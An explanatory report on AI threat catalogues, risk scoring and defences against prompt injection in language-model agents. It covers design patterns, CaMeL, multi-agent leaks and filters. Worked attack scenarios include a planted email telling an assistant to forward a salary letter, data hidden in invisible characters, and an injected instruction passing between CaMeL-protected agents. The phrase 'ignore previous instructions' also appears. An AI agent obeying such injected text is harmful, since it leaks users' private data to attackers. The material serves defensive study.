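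Better data also requires shared names. If one company records an incident as "plugin abuse" and another records the same kind of incident as "unauthorised tool use", nobody can count them together. But the names have to stay fairly stable. In September 2025 MITRE renamed "LLM Plugin Compromise" as "AI Agent Tool Invocation", and with monthly releases organisations may often have to update old records.

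The marketplace can't use ATLAS case studies to estimate how often it will face each attack. If half of them involved prompt injection, it could not conclude that half of the attacks on its own systems would. It would do better to use ATLAS to decide which attacks to look for, then check its own logs, shopper complaints and test results to find out which ones occur.

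## Design patterns that limit prompt injection in language-model agents

Several of the agent techniques in ATLAS, including attacks on OpenClaw, depend on prompt injection. In 2025 researchers published a set of design patterns against it. They assumed that attackers will sometimes fool the language model, so the patterns limit what the rest of the system lets the model do afterwards.

### Prompt injection as an attack pattern

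The attacker wants an agent to do something its user did not ask for, such as sending private data to a stranger. The attack works only if the attacker can put text where the agent will read it and the agent has tools (programs it can call) that can do what the attacker wants.

In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants an instruction in something the agent will fetch, as the dishonest seller did with a product page, and waits for the model to follow it. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instruction into the agent. Neither requires access to the model's weights or training data.

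This description applies to any language model, so any agent that reads untrusted text has the weakness, but models differ in how often they follow injected instructions. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tried the same injected instructions on five models. The attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 and never against GPT-5.5. The researchers warn that this doesn't show GPT-5.5 is immune, because in a large separate exercise, attackers who adapted their text had some success against every frontier model they tried.

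### The comparison with SQL injection

The programmer Simon Willison named prompt injection. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains that he named it after SQL injection because both come from the same mistake, in which a program joins trusted and untrusted text into one string.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, accepts that the two attacks look alike but argues that they need different treatment. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection because a database handles commands and data differently. A language model makes no such distinction and only predicts the next token from the ones before it, whoever wrote them. Developers can mark an email as data or train the model to prioritise the user's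 instructions, which makes an attack less likely to work but doesn't create a boundary between instructions and data.

Prompt injection has the same basic cause as SQL injection, but it has no equivalent of the parameterised query. The shared name can therefore mislead a developer who knows web security, who might buy a product that claims to provide one and then give an agent access to every customer's orders. David C reports that many experienced security professionals misunderstand prompt injection in this way.

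He prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges for them. Programmers can usually repair a confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". Designers should therefore ask what would happen if an attacker could use the agent's tools directly. He also recommends a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger can't open an employee's salary letter, so an assistant reading the stranger's email shouldn't be able to either.

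### Six patterns and an email assistant

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe six patterns based on this approach. Their guiding principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable security guarantees, so each pattern restricts what the agent can do to make it more secure.

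Suppose Ana, who works for the marketplace, has an assistant that can search her inbox, read messages and send emails. She asks it to send Bob in accounts a summary of this week's invoices. One message, sent by an attacker, looks like an invoice but contains an instruction to forward Ana's latest salary letter to an outside address. An unprotected assistant chooses each action after reading the result of the previous one, so it may find the letter and send it.

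The action-selector pattern prevents the model from seeing the result of any action. The developer writes a short list of actions in advance, such as "forward all messages labelled as invoices to accounts". The model only matches the user's request to one of these actions, so it never reads a message from an attacker.

With plan-then-execute, the model lists its steps before it reads any mail, such as searching for this week's invoices and then emailing Bob. It may read the invoices afterwards to write the email, but nothing it reads can add or replace a step. Emailing an outside address is not in the plan, so the software doesn't allow it.

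The map-reduce pattern is named after a method of dividing large computations among many machines. A separate copy of the model, without tools, reads each message and may return only values in a fixed format, such as whether the message is an invoice and for how much. An ordinary program then combines the values, or another model writes the email from them. The pattern prevents any message from affecting how the assistant reads the others, and it keeps free text away from the model that can send email.

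Willison proposed the dual LLM pattern in 2023, and map-reduce is a special case of it. A privileged model plans and uses tools but is not allowed to read untrusted text. A quarantined model without tools reads that text, and its summary goes into a variable such as `$SUMMARY`. The privileged model can then tell a conventional program to send `$SUMMARY` to Bob without seeing the contents, which the program fills in only when it sends the message.

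In code-then-execute, the model writes the entire plan as a program before anything reads the mail:

`invoices = search_inbox("invoices this week")`

`summary = quarantined_model("Summarise these", invoices)`

`send_email("bob@marketplace.example", summary)`

The computer runs these lines no matter what the invoices contain. A program can also include conditions and loops, so it is more flexible than a fixed list of steps.

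Context-minimisation guards against instructions hidden in the user's own request, which the user might have pasted from a website without noticing. The model first turns the request into a search. The software then deletes the request from the model's context, so the pasted text can't influence how the model presents the results. In Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' example, this prevents a customer from getting a car dealer's chatbot to offer a large discount.

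They discuss plan-then-execute, code-then-execute and dual LLM for an email assistant. The table applies all six patterns to Ana's.

| Pattern | What the attacker's email can still do | What Ana loses |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | Reach Bob as an ordinary forwarded message, which he may believe | Summaries, and any request the developer did not foresee |
| Plan-then-execute | Change the text of the summary, for example by inserting a false bank account number | Requests such as "do what my manager asks in her last email" |
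| Map-reduce | Pass itself off as an invoice and report a false amount | Free-text summaries, and questions that require comparing messages |
| Dual LLM | Change the summary, and supply a false address if the assistant has to look up Bob's in an email | Tasks in which the planning model must react to what a message says |
| Code-then-execute | The same as with dual LLM, and influence which of the program's existing branches runs | Tasks whose steps nobody can write down before reading the mail |
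| Context-minimisation | Everything it could do to an unprotected assistant | Answers that take account of her exact wording |

How much these leftovers matter depends on the task. If the attacker's email got the salary letter into the summary, the summary would still go only to Bob. But suppose Ana asked the assistant to reply to the attacker's message with the information it requests. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe how a hidden instruction could then make the assistant search for extra information and encode it in the reply with invisible characters. The assistant would still have followed its plan to search and reply. Asking Ana to approve the email first might not help, since she couldn't see those characters.

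In the map-reduce pattern, the damage a false invoice can do also depends on how the program combines the results. A false invoice for £1 million would make a sum of the amounts wrong by £1 million, but a count of the invoices wrong by only one.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect an email assistant to lose little by following a fixed plan, because its steps should seldom depend on what outsiders write. That is plausible for the invoices but less so for "deal with the requests in my inbox", a job many people would want to hand over. *ActGuard* (2026), which presents a rival defence, tested agents on tasks that required them to adapt to what they found, and reports that restricting an agent's tools too early may block legitimate steps later.

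### Ten case studies

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues work through ten applications, from a file-search assistant to a chatbot that helps with medical diagnosis. They use the dual LLM pattern in five of them, more than any other pattern. They reason about which attacks each design would stop but do not measure attack rates.

The product recommender most resembles the marketplace's shopping assistant. It summarises customer reviews, and a naive version might follow an instruction in a review to recommend a different product. In the map-reduce version, a separate model reduces each review to fixed categories such as "good price" and "easy to use", and the program combines the results. A malicious review can still falsely praise its own product, as any fake review could, but it can't affect what the assistant reports about a competitor's. A program that ranks job applicants can process each CV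 in the same way.

A strict design can make a programming assistant that reads outside documentation less useful. The quarantined model converts the documentation into a formal list of functions, for example with names of at most 30 characters. An injected instruction would be unlikely to survive this conversion, but the assistant also loses the documentation's explanations and examples.

The file-search assistant shows a weakness of fixed plans. Even if the plan allows only finding and moving files, an injected instruction could make the assistant find sensitive files and put them on a public network drive. The analyst therefore has to consider what the permitted steps could do together, and with which files.

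Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend combining patterns and applying ordinary precautions to every agent, such as giving it no more access than its user has. Their designs for a chatbot that answers questions about medicines show why one pattern may not be enough. Even if the chatbot deletes the patient's question and shows only passages from the official leaflet, a manipulative question could still steer the search away from the passage on who should not take the medicine.

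### CaMeL

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov et al., 2025) presents CaMeL ("capabilities for machine learning"), a working implementation of code-then-execute designed partly to close a gap in the dual LLM pattern. Suppose Ana asks the assistant to send Bob a contract and says his address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model never reads the notes, so the quarantined model has to find the address. An instruction planted in the notes could make the quarantined model return the attacker's address, and the assistant would then send the contract to the attacker even though the steps of its plan hadn't changed.

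CaMeL runs the program in a special interpreter that attaches tags, called capabilities, to each value. The tags record where the value came from and who may read it. As Willison explains, an address that the quarantined model extracts from an untrusted document is also untrusted. Before the program sends an email, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. If the policy allows contracts to go only to known addresses, the interpreter can stop the email or ask Ana to approve it.

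Somebody has to write these policies and keep them up to date. Debenedetti and colleagues also acknowledge the danger of user fatigue. If the assistant asks Ana to approve something every few minutes, she may start approving everything.

"Defeating Prompt Injections by Design" says that CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 realistic tasks, such as managing emails or using an online bank, and 629 security test cases. Later tests support the security claim but also show that CaMeL can prevent agents from finishing a lot of legitimate work.

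Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo so that several agents shared each task, and ran 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. The rate fell most for GPT-4.1, to 0.5%. The team ran CaMeL without policies, so these figures measure the protection from the fixed program alone.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on a second benchmark, with 112 professional tasks. It lowered the share of tasks completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models. The task is harder partly because the model has to write code for handling a tool's output before seeing any, so the researchers had to add descriptions of the output formats. Stronger models may cope better because they are better at planning and writing code.

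Other tests found larger losses. *SecureClaw* (2026) ran the released CaMeL code on AgentDojo through an adapter. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but with no attack present CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks, while the paper's own competing system completed 59. The adapter may account for some of the difference. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, report that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halved its success on AgentDojo's banking tasks. The figures come from different setups, so they don't give a single estimate of how much CaMeL's protection reduces task completion. An organisation would have to measure the reduction with its own model, tools and policies.

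As of October 2026, no published study seems to have measured these patterns in agents that people use for everyday work. Such a study could show whether users accept that the agent can no longer do some tasks or switch the protection off.

### Where the guarantee stops

CaMeL's guarantee covers a single agent, and Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that it can fail when agents give one another instructions. They connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked them to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. One agent read the applicant database, where the researchers had planted an instruction to email the data to an outsider. A coordinating agent pasted the summary into its request to a third agent, which sends messages. The third agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its plan included the email to the outsider.

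Each agent followed its own plan, yet the data went to the outsider. Every attack that succeeded against CaMeL in the larger test worked this way. To prevent this, Peters-Gill and colleagues make agents pass instructions and data to one another separately, and the interpreter enforces the separation. This resembles a parameterised query, but the boundary is between programs, where software can enforce it, rather than inside the model. The change reduced successful attacks from 0.2% to none and lowered task completion by a further 3.2 percentage points on the second benchmark.

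Value tracking can also miss leaks. Garby and colleagues describe a program that sets a variable to "rich" and changes it only if a customer's balance is low. CaMeL marks the variable as secret when the program changes it. If the balance is high, the program doesn't change the variable, so it stays public even though it reveals that the customer is rich. Another part of the program can then send an email that depends on it. Garby and colleagues built a system with mathematically proven tracking to avoid such leaks.

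An attacker may also exploit steps that are already in the plan. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applied CaMeL's structure to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. An additional check was meant to detect fake cookie banners, but it had trouble telling them from genuine ones without making the agent less useful. The protection therefore depended again on a model's judgement of what was on the screen.

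### Limits and filters

Some defences that the literature on agents calls "patterns" offer no such guarantee. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) presents twelve patterns for security, reliability, monitoring and cost control, eight of them adapted from ordinary software. Two of the new ones concern prompt injection. "Tool Scope Sandbox" checks every action against lists of allowed folders, commands and websites. "Prompt Guard" scans text for known injection templates, attempts to override the agent's instructions, and disguised text.

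Yu puts the sandbox and Prompt Guard in the security category and recommends using them together. The sandbox prevents the agent from running any command that isn't on its list, however an attacker words the request. Prompt Guard is a filter, so its success depends on whether a new attack resembles those its designers knew about. Yu's case study measures how the code for concerns such as security is scattered across an agent framework, not how well the patterns stop attacks.

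*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes another filter as a design pattern, in which software scans a tool's output before the model reads it. Four independent papers published between April and July 2026 had used this idea without a common name. This is better evidence of a recurring solution than Heiland and colleagues had for most of their 70 patterns, which appeared in only one source. Recurrence shows that developers find a solution attractive, but it does not show that the solution works.

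Suppose a filter catches 99% of malicious emails, and an attacker sends Ana 100 different ones. If each has an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one does is:

`1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%`

Real attempts aren't independent, and an attacker who learns from failures could do better. David C points out that there are endless ways to rephrase an instruction such as "ignore previous instructions". Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *AutoDojo* that adaptive attackers have defeated many published filters, while defences that track where information came from have resisted them better.

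Structural limits can also fail, usually because their designers allowed the agent to do too much. For example, a sandbox that lets the assistant email any address would not stop it from leaking the salary letter. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025), a guide to the plan-then-execute pattern, therefore advises developers to combine the pattern with other established security controls. These can include filters, as long as nobody relies on them to catch every attack.

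Neither kind of defence can verify that an invoice is true. The false bank account number in Bob's summary does not violate the plan, and a filter may miss it because the invoice need not contain any instructions. Bob would do better to check the number against the one on file for the supplier, as he should with an invoice that arrives by post.

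## Using a catalogue to estimate risk

A catalogue entry describes an attack in general, so estimating the risk to a particular system also requires facts about that system: how many people can reach the part the attack exploits, how many of them would try the attack, how often it would succeed, and how much harm each success would do.

Suppose 5,000 sellers can edit the product pages that the marketplace's shopping assistant reads. In a year, 0.2% of them try prompt injection, 30% of those who try succeed, and each success costs the marketplace £2,000. With these invented figures, the expected loss is:

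`5,000 × 0.2% × 30% × £2,000 = £6,000 a year`

The rival marketplace has 50 employees, and its assistant reads only pages that they write. If the other figures were the same, the company's expected loss would be £60 a year. Both companies would find the same entry for prompt injection in ATLAS.

The marketplace can count its sellers, and it can measure the success rate by planting harmless instructions in test pages. It is much harder to estimate what share of sellers would try an attack. If the true share could be anywhere from 0.02% to 2%, the expected loss could be anywhere from £600 to £60,000, however carefully the marketplace measures everything else. The case studies in ATLAS can't provide this estimate, because which attacks they include depends on who reports them.

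### How FRAME scores attacks

*FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) proposes a way to turn a list of attacks into a ranking for a specific system. Someone who knows the system well fills in a questionnaire with one type of attacker in mind, such as a customer or an employee. Of the 33 questions, 18 are about how feasible attacks would be, for example how easily the attacker could alter the training data. Another 11 are about how severe various harms would be, and the remaining four are about the model and its use. ChatGPT rewrites the questions to suit the system, so that the person answering doesn't need to know about attacks on machine learning.

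FRAME converts the answers about feasibility and harm into numbers between 0 and 1. It also has a table linking each attack to the conditions it needs and the harms it can cause. A backdoor, for instance, needs access to the training data, while evasion doesn't.

FRAME then scores each attack in these steps:

1. It multiplies the scores of all the conditions that the attack needs. It does this separately for digital attacks, such as editing a photo, and physical ones, such as taping over part of a real knife.
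2. It takes the logarithm of each product and rescales the results, so that the most feasible attack on the system gets 1 and the least feasible gets 0.
3. It multiplies this figure by the attack's average success rate in published experiments on similar systems. The result is the attack's likelihood.
4. It combines the digital and physical likelihoods, multiplies by the harm, and puts the result on a scale from 0 to 10.

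The fourth step uses these formulas:

`overall likelihood = 1 − (1 − digital likelihood) × (1 − physical likelihood)`

`score = 10 × overall likelihood × harm`

Suppose evasion of the photo checker has a rescaled feasibility of 0.9 and a published success rate of 70% when the seller edits the photo. The digital likelihood is then 0.63. If the figures for taping over the blade are 0.5 and 40%, the physical likelihood is 0.20. The overall likelihood is 1 − 0.37 × 0.80, or about 0.70. If the marketplace rates the harm at 0.8, the attack scores about 5.6. (All the inputs are invented.)

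Some attacks get a score of zero because the attacker lacks something the attack requires. For example, if the photo checker returns only "knife" or "no knife", FRAME rules out attacks that rely on the checker's probabilities.

The success rates come from a database of attacks in papers published since 2010. Shapira and colleagues used ChatGPT-4o to extract the figures, then checked 50 records by hand and gave them an average accuracy score of 0.8. When the database has no close match for a system, FRAME loosens the matching criteria step by step and gives less weight to the looser matches.

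### Six systems and their experts

Shapira and colleagues tried FRAME on six working systems. The table gives results for five of them and omits the sixth, which rates how relevant products are to a shopper's search.

| System | Attacker | Top-ranked attack | Score | Experts' rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks product reviews by quality | Someone posing as a buyer | Evasion by trial and error | 5.98 | 9/10 |
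| Detects malicious email | An outside sender | Evasion by trial and error | 7.48 | 9/10 |
| Directs traffic in a mobile network | Infected devices | Clean-label backdoor | 7.00 | 10/10 |
| Chooses the main photo for a product | A seller | Evasion by trial and error | 7.48 | 8/10 |
| Aims a satellite's communication beams | Infected devices | Evasion by trial and error | 7.39 | 10/10 |

Three specialists in attacks on machine learning jointly rated how well the ranking matched the real risks. The average for all six systems was 9/10. People who worked on each system also largely agreed that FRAME had picked out the most serious threats.

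The rankings differed in sensible ways. For the email filter, the top five included two attacks on privacy, which Shapira and colleagues attribute to the sensitive nature of email and to legal requirements. For the satellite, the top five included two attacks that slow a model down with inputs that take a long time to process. FRAME's main advantage over a fixed list of top risks, such as the Berryville Institute's, is that its ranking depends on the system. People who could not have drawn up a ranking themselves can also get one from FRAME and see which answers led to it.

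The high ratings are weak evidence that the rankings are right. The specialists saw FRAME's results before they gave their opinions, and a plausible list is easy to agree with. It would have been better to have them rank the attacks first, or to compare FRAME's rankings with the results of real attacks on the six systems. Agreement from the people who worked on the systems is even weaker evidence, because they had supplied the answers about harm. If they told FRAME that wrong outputs would be very damaging, they were likely to agree when it ranked attacks that cause wrong outputs highest.

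### What the scores leave out

FRAME has no measure of attacker interest. The person answering chooses a type of attacker but is not asked how many such attackers exist or what they would gain. Two attacks could therefore get the same score even if hundreds of sellers want to carry out one and nobody wants to carry out the other. The specialists also suggested adding a question about how many queries an attack needs, since monitoring may catch one that needs a great many.

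The published success rates are a doubtful substitute for testing the system itself. FRAME assumes that an attack works about as well on one system as on others of the same general kind, and its questionnaire describes a model's structure only in broad terms such as "deep learning" or "decision trees". Yet in the experiments on altered inputs, success rates varied widely even between models trained by the same method. The database's coverage is also uneven, with 56% of its publications on computer vision and only 4% of its records on attacks against availability. Researchers probably publish more successful attacks than failed ones, which would make the average success rates too high.

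The rescaling in the second step makes it hard to compare scores between systems. The most feasible attack always gets 1, so a well-protected system can score as high as a poorly protected one. If the marketplace made every attack on its photo checker ten times less feasible, the scores might hardly change. Shapira and colleagues nevertheless attribute the satellite system's high scores to the nature of that system. The ranking within one system is more trustworthy, although it still depends on how the questions divide up the conditions. Splitting one condition into two would usually lower the score of every attack that needs it, because FRAME would multiply by an extra number below 1.

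The method for updating scores after a defence is also flawed. For example, if a developer trains a model on altered inputs, the method multiplies the attack's old score by its new success rate. A score of 6.0 falls to 1.8 if the attack now succeeds 30% of the time. But the old score already includes the old success rate. If that was 60%, the attack has become half as successful, so its score should fall to 3.0. The mistake exaggerates the benefit of the defence, so an owner could move on to other threats too early.

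### Starting from the system's parts

In *Threat Modeling for AI*, Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025) of the chip maker Intel start from the system instead of a list of attacks. They sort the assets of AI systems, meaning the parts that need protection, into eight types, including datasets, inputs, outputs and a model's parameters.

The analyst asks what an attacker could do to each asset. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues distinguish nine abilities: four degrees of reading, four degrees of writing, and preventing others from using the asset. One of the nine, "contribute", means adding material without being able to read or change the rest. A seller who hides an instruction in a product page has this ability over the assistant's prompt, since they can't see the shopper's question but can add text beside it. Ordinary security analysis usually records only whether an attacker can violate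 an asset's integrity, so it would not show how little access the seller needs.

The analyst then compares these abilities with a catalogue of known attacks and the minimum abilities each one requires. For a backdoor, an attacker must be able to contribute to the training data and make small changes to inputs once the model is in use. A seller has both abilities if the marketplace trains its photo checker on uploads, but only the second if it trains on its employees' photos. In the latter case, the analyst can rule out a backdoor planted by a seller acting alone. The analyst must consider each attacker's abilities separately, because an employee who can add training photos and a seller who can upload new ones would have to work together to plant and use a backdoor.

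The best argument for this approach is that the analyst can reuse the work. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues point out that someone who starts from a catalogue such as ATLAS must examine the whole product again for each new attack. In their approach, the list of abilities stays the same until the product changes, and the analyst only has to check each new attack against the list. Their software does this check automatically.

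A catalogue also lets people with different expertise work together. A hardware engineer might discover a fault that allows someone to briefly alter a model's parameters while it is running. The engineer can record this ability without knowing anything about attacks on AI, and the comparison will show which attacks this ability makes possible.

The approach can also cover parts that the marketplace buys from others and can't inspect. The analyst writes down what an attacker might have been able to do to a supplier's model and gives reasons, such as the supplier's reputation or how many researchers have studied the model. Other people can then challenge these assumptions, which may still be wrong. For example, a well-known company can train a model on poisoned text without realising it.

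Despite its different starting point, the approach still needs a collection of known attacks to compare with an attacker's abilities in its second stage. This comparison can't identify an attack that nobody has described, although some dangers are obvious from the abilities alone, such as an outsider being able to read a private dataset. The approach also shows only whether an attack is possible. An analyst may learn that a backdoor and model extraction are both possible, but not which is more likely or would do more harm, which FRAME tries to assess.

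Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues illustrate the approach with a system that answers questions from company documents and an agent that writes programs in the language Rust. In one attack, the agent adds a company's internal software package to a project without specifying the company's private registry. The build tool then downloads a malicious package that the attacker has published under the same name. The paper doesn't compare this approach with one based on ATLAS, so the examples don't show whether it finds more problems. The examples also use terms outside the standard vocabulary. The programming agent's assets include access to a command line and stored credentials, which don't fit neatly into the eight types, and the analysis of the document system uses an "execute" ability that isn't one of the nine. Agents may therefore need a longer list.

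Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues think analysts will do best with both perspectives. The marketplace could start from its assets to find which attacks are possible, then estimate interest, success rates and harm for those that remain.

### Whether catalogues help people

FRAME and the asset-centric approach are both based on the assumption that people do better security work when someone has organised the knowledge for them. Two studies from 2015 tested this assumption on ordinary software and systems, not machine learning, and their results differed.

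*Do Security Patterns Really Help Designers?* (Yskout, Scandariato and Joosen, 2015) reports a study of 32 teams of master's students on a software architecture course. The teams designed a banking system of realistic size, some with a collection of security patterns and some without. Having the patterns made no detectable difference to the security of the designs or the teams' productivity, but the teams still preferred to have them. With only 32 teams, the study could have missed a modest benefit, and experienced designers might have made better use of the patterns. Still, the result suggests that users may approve of a catalogue that does not help them, and the same caution applies to the ratings of FRAME.

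*The Role of Catalogues of Threats and Security Controls in Security Risk Assessment* (De Gramatica, Labunets and colleagues, 2015) describes a study with air traffic management professionals. Participants who weren't security specialists assessed risks using either an air traffic catalogue or a general one. Security specialists used the same method without a catalogue. The two groups identified threats and protective measures of similar quality.

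This is encouraging for organisations that have no security specialists. However, the comparison doesn't show how well the non-specialists would have done without a catalogue, so the assessment method or their knowledge of air traffic may partly explain their results. Non-specialists worried about finding their way around a catalogue, especially a large, general one, while specialists valued it as a source of shared terms and a check that they had forgotten nothing.

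The two tasks also differed. A list of threats can remind someone of a danger they would otherwise overlook, but a designer who picks a security pattern still has to fit it into a system correctly. That may explain why only the second study had encouraging results, though this is a guess because the studies differed in so many ways. If so, ATLAS should be more useful to the marketplace for finding threats than for fixing them. The marketplace's engineers might also get more from a short selection of entries that apply to shopping assistants than from the full catalogue.

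### Counting techniques

Security teams have traditionally judged attackers partly by how many techniques they use. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) had the data to examine this practice. For *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, they studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and matched 13,873 observed actions to techniques in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. The people behind these accounts used AI to attack others rather than attacking AI systems, so the study does not estimate how often anyone attacks a photo checker or a shopping assistant.

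Anthropic reports that the most skilled attackers used only slightly more techniques than the least skilled, averaging about 20 compared with about 16. It explains the small difference by saying that AI can now carry out highly technical tasks for people who lack the skill to do them.

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the attacker's profile, how much the AI model contributed, and the actual or possible damage. The correlation between this score and the number of techniques was 0.27, so the number of techniques accounts for only about 7% of the variation in the scores. The operators of a spying campaign that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025 got the maximum score with 30 techniques, while several low-risk attackers used more than 30. The spies stood out because they had built software around the model that let it carry out many stages of an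 attack with little human help, which ATT&CK had no entry for at the time.

The kind of technique was more informative. The 54 attackers who used AI to move between computers inside a network scored 56.4 on average, compared with 46.8 for all accounts.

These findings depend on a score that Anthropic designed itself. Guru and colleagues also included only accounts with enough detail to map, so they may have left out attackers whom Anthropic saw using only a few techniques. That could have narrowed the gap between the least and most skilled. Even so, the study is a good reason not to judge risk by counting catalogue entries. The same probably applies to AI systems under attack. A shopping assistant open to ten techniques isn't necessarily in more danger than one open to a single technique that every seller can use.

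The score also adds its parts, while FRAME multiplies them. With multiplication, an account of an attacker who has written working malware but has no known victim would score zero and be overlooked. Guru and colleagues chose addition to avoid this, and they accept that their scores therefore don't predict whether an attack will succeed. Addition suits a company deciding which accounts to investigate first, but multiplication suits the marketplace better when it estimates a loss, since an attack that nobody can carry out causes no loss.

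### When two models fail together

So far each estimate has concerned one system at a time. A weakness that two models share matters most when someone relies on both. Suppose the marketplace sends every photo to two checkers and publishes a listing only if neither finds a knife. Each checker is fooled by 10% of the altered photos that sellers upload. (These numbers are illustrative.) The chance that a photo fools both is:

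`chance of fooling the first × chance of fooling the second, given that it fooled the first`

If the checkers' mistakes are independent, fooling the first makes no difference to the second, and the result is:

`10% × 10% = 1%`

If 60% of the photos that fool the first checker also fool the second, the result is six times as high:

`10% × 60% = 6%`

Out of 1,000 altered photos, 100 fool the first checker. If the two checkers make mistakes independently, the second stops 90 of those and lets 10 through. With the shared weakness, it stops only 40 and lets 60 through, so the marketplace gets less than half the benefit from paying for a second checker.

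The marketplace can't work out how often an altered photo fools both checkers from their separate error rates, because each checker fails 10% of the time whether or not they fail on the same photos. It has to run the same altered photos through both and count how many fool both. The experiments on transferability suggest that the overlap is often large, even between different methods, but varies too much for the marketplace to assume a figure. The count may also underestimate the risk from a determined seller, who could adjust a photo until it fools both checkers.

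Shared failures reduce risk when either attack alone is enough to do harm, but increase it when the attacker has to get past both defences. FRAME's formula for combining digital and physical attacks assumes that they succeed independently, and it gave an overall likelihood of about 0.70 for the marketplace's photo checker. If taping over the blade worked only in cases where editing the photo would also have worked, the likelihood would be 0.63, because taping would add nothing.

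The overlap also matters to anyone exposed to losses at several companies. Suppose two marketplaces use one checker each, and sellers upload the same altered photos to both. Each checker misses 10% of the photos. If the checkers share a weakness, neither marketplace's expected loss changes, and neither does the average loss of an insurer that covers both. But the chance that a photo gets past both checkers rises from 1% to 6%, so the insurer should expect to pay both claims more often.
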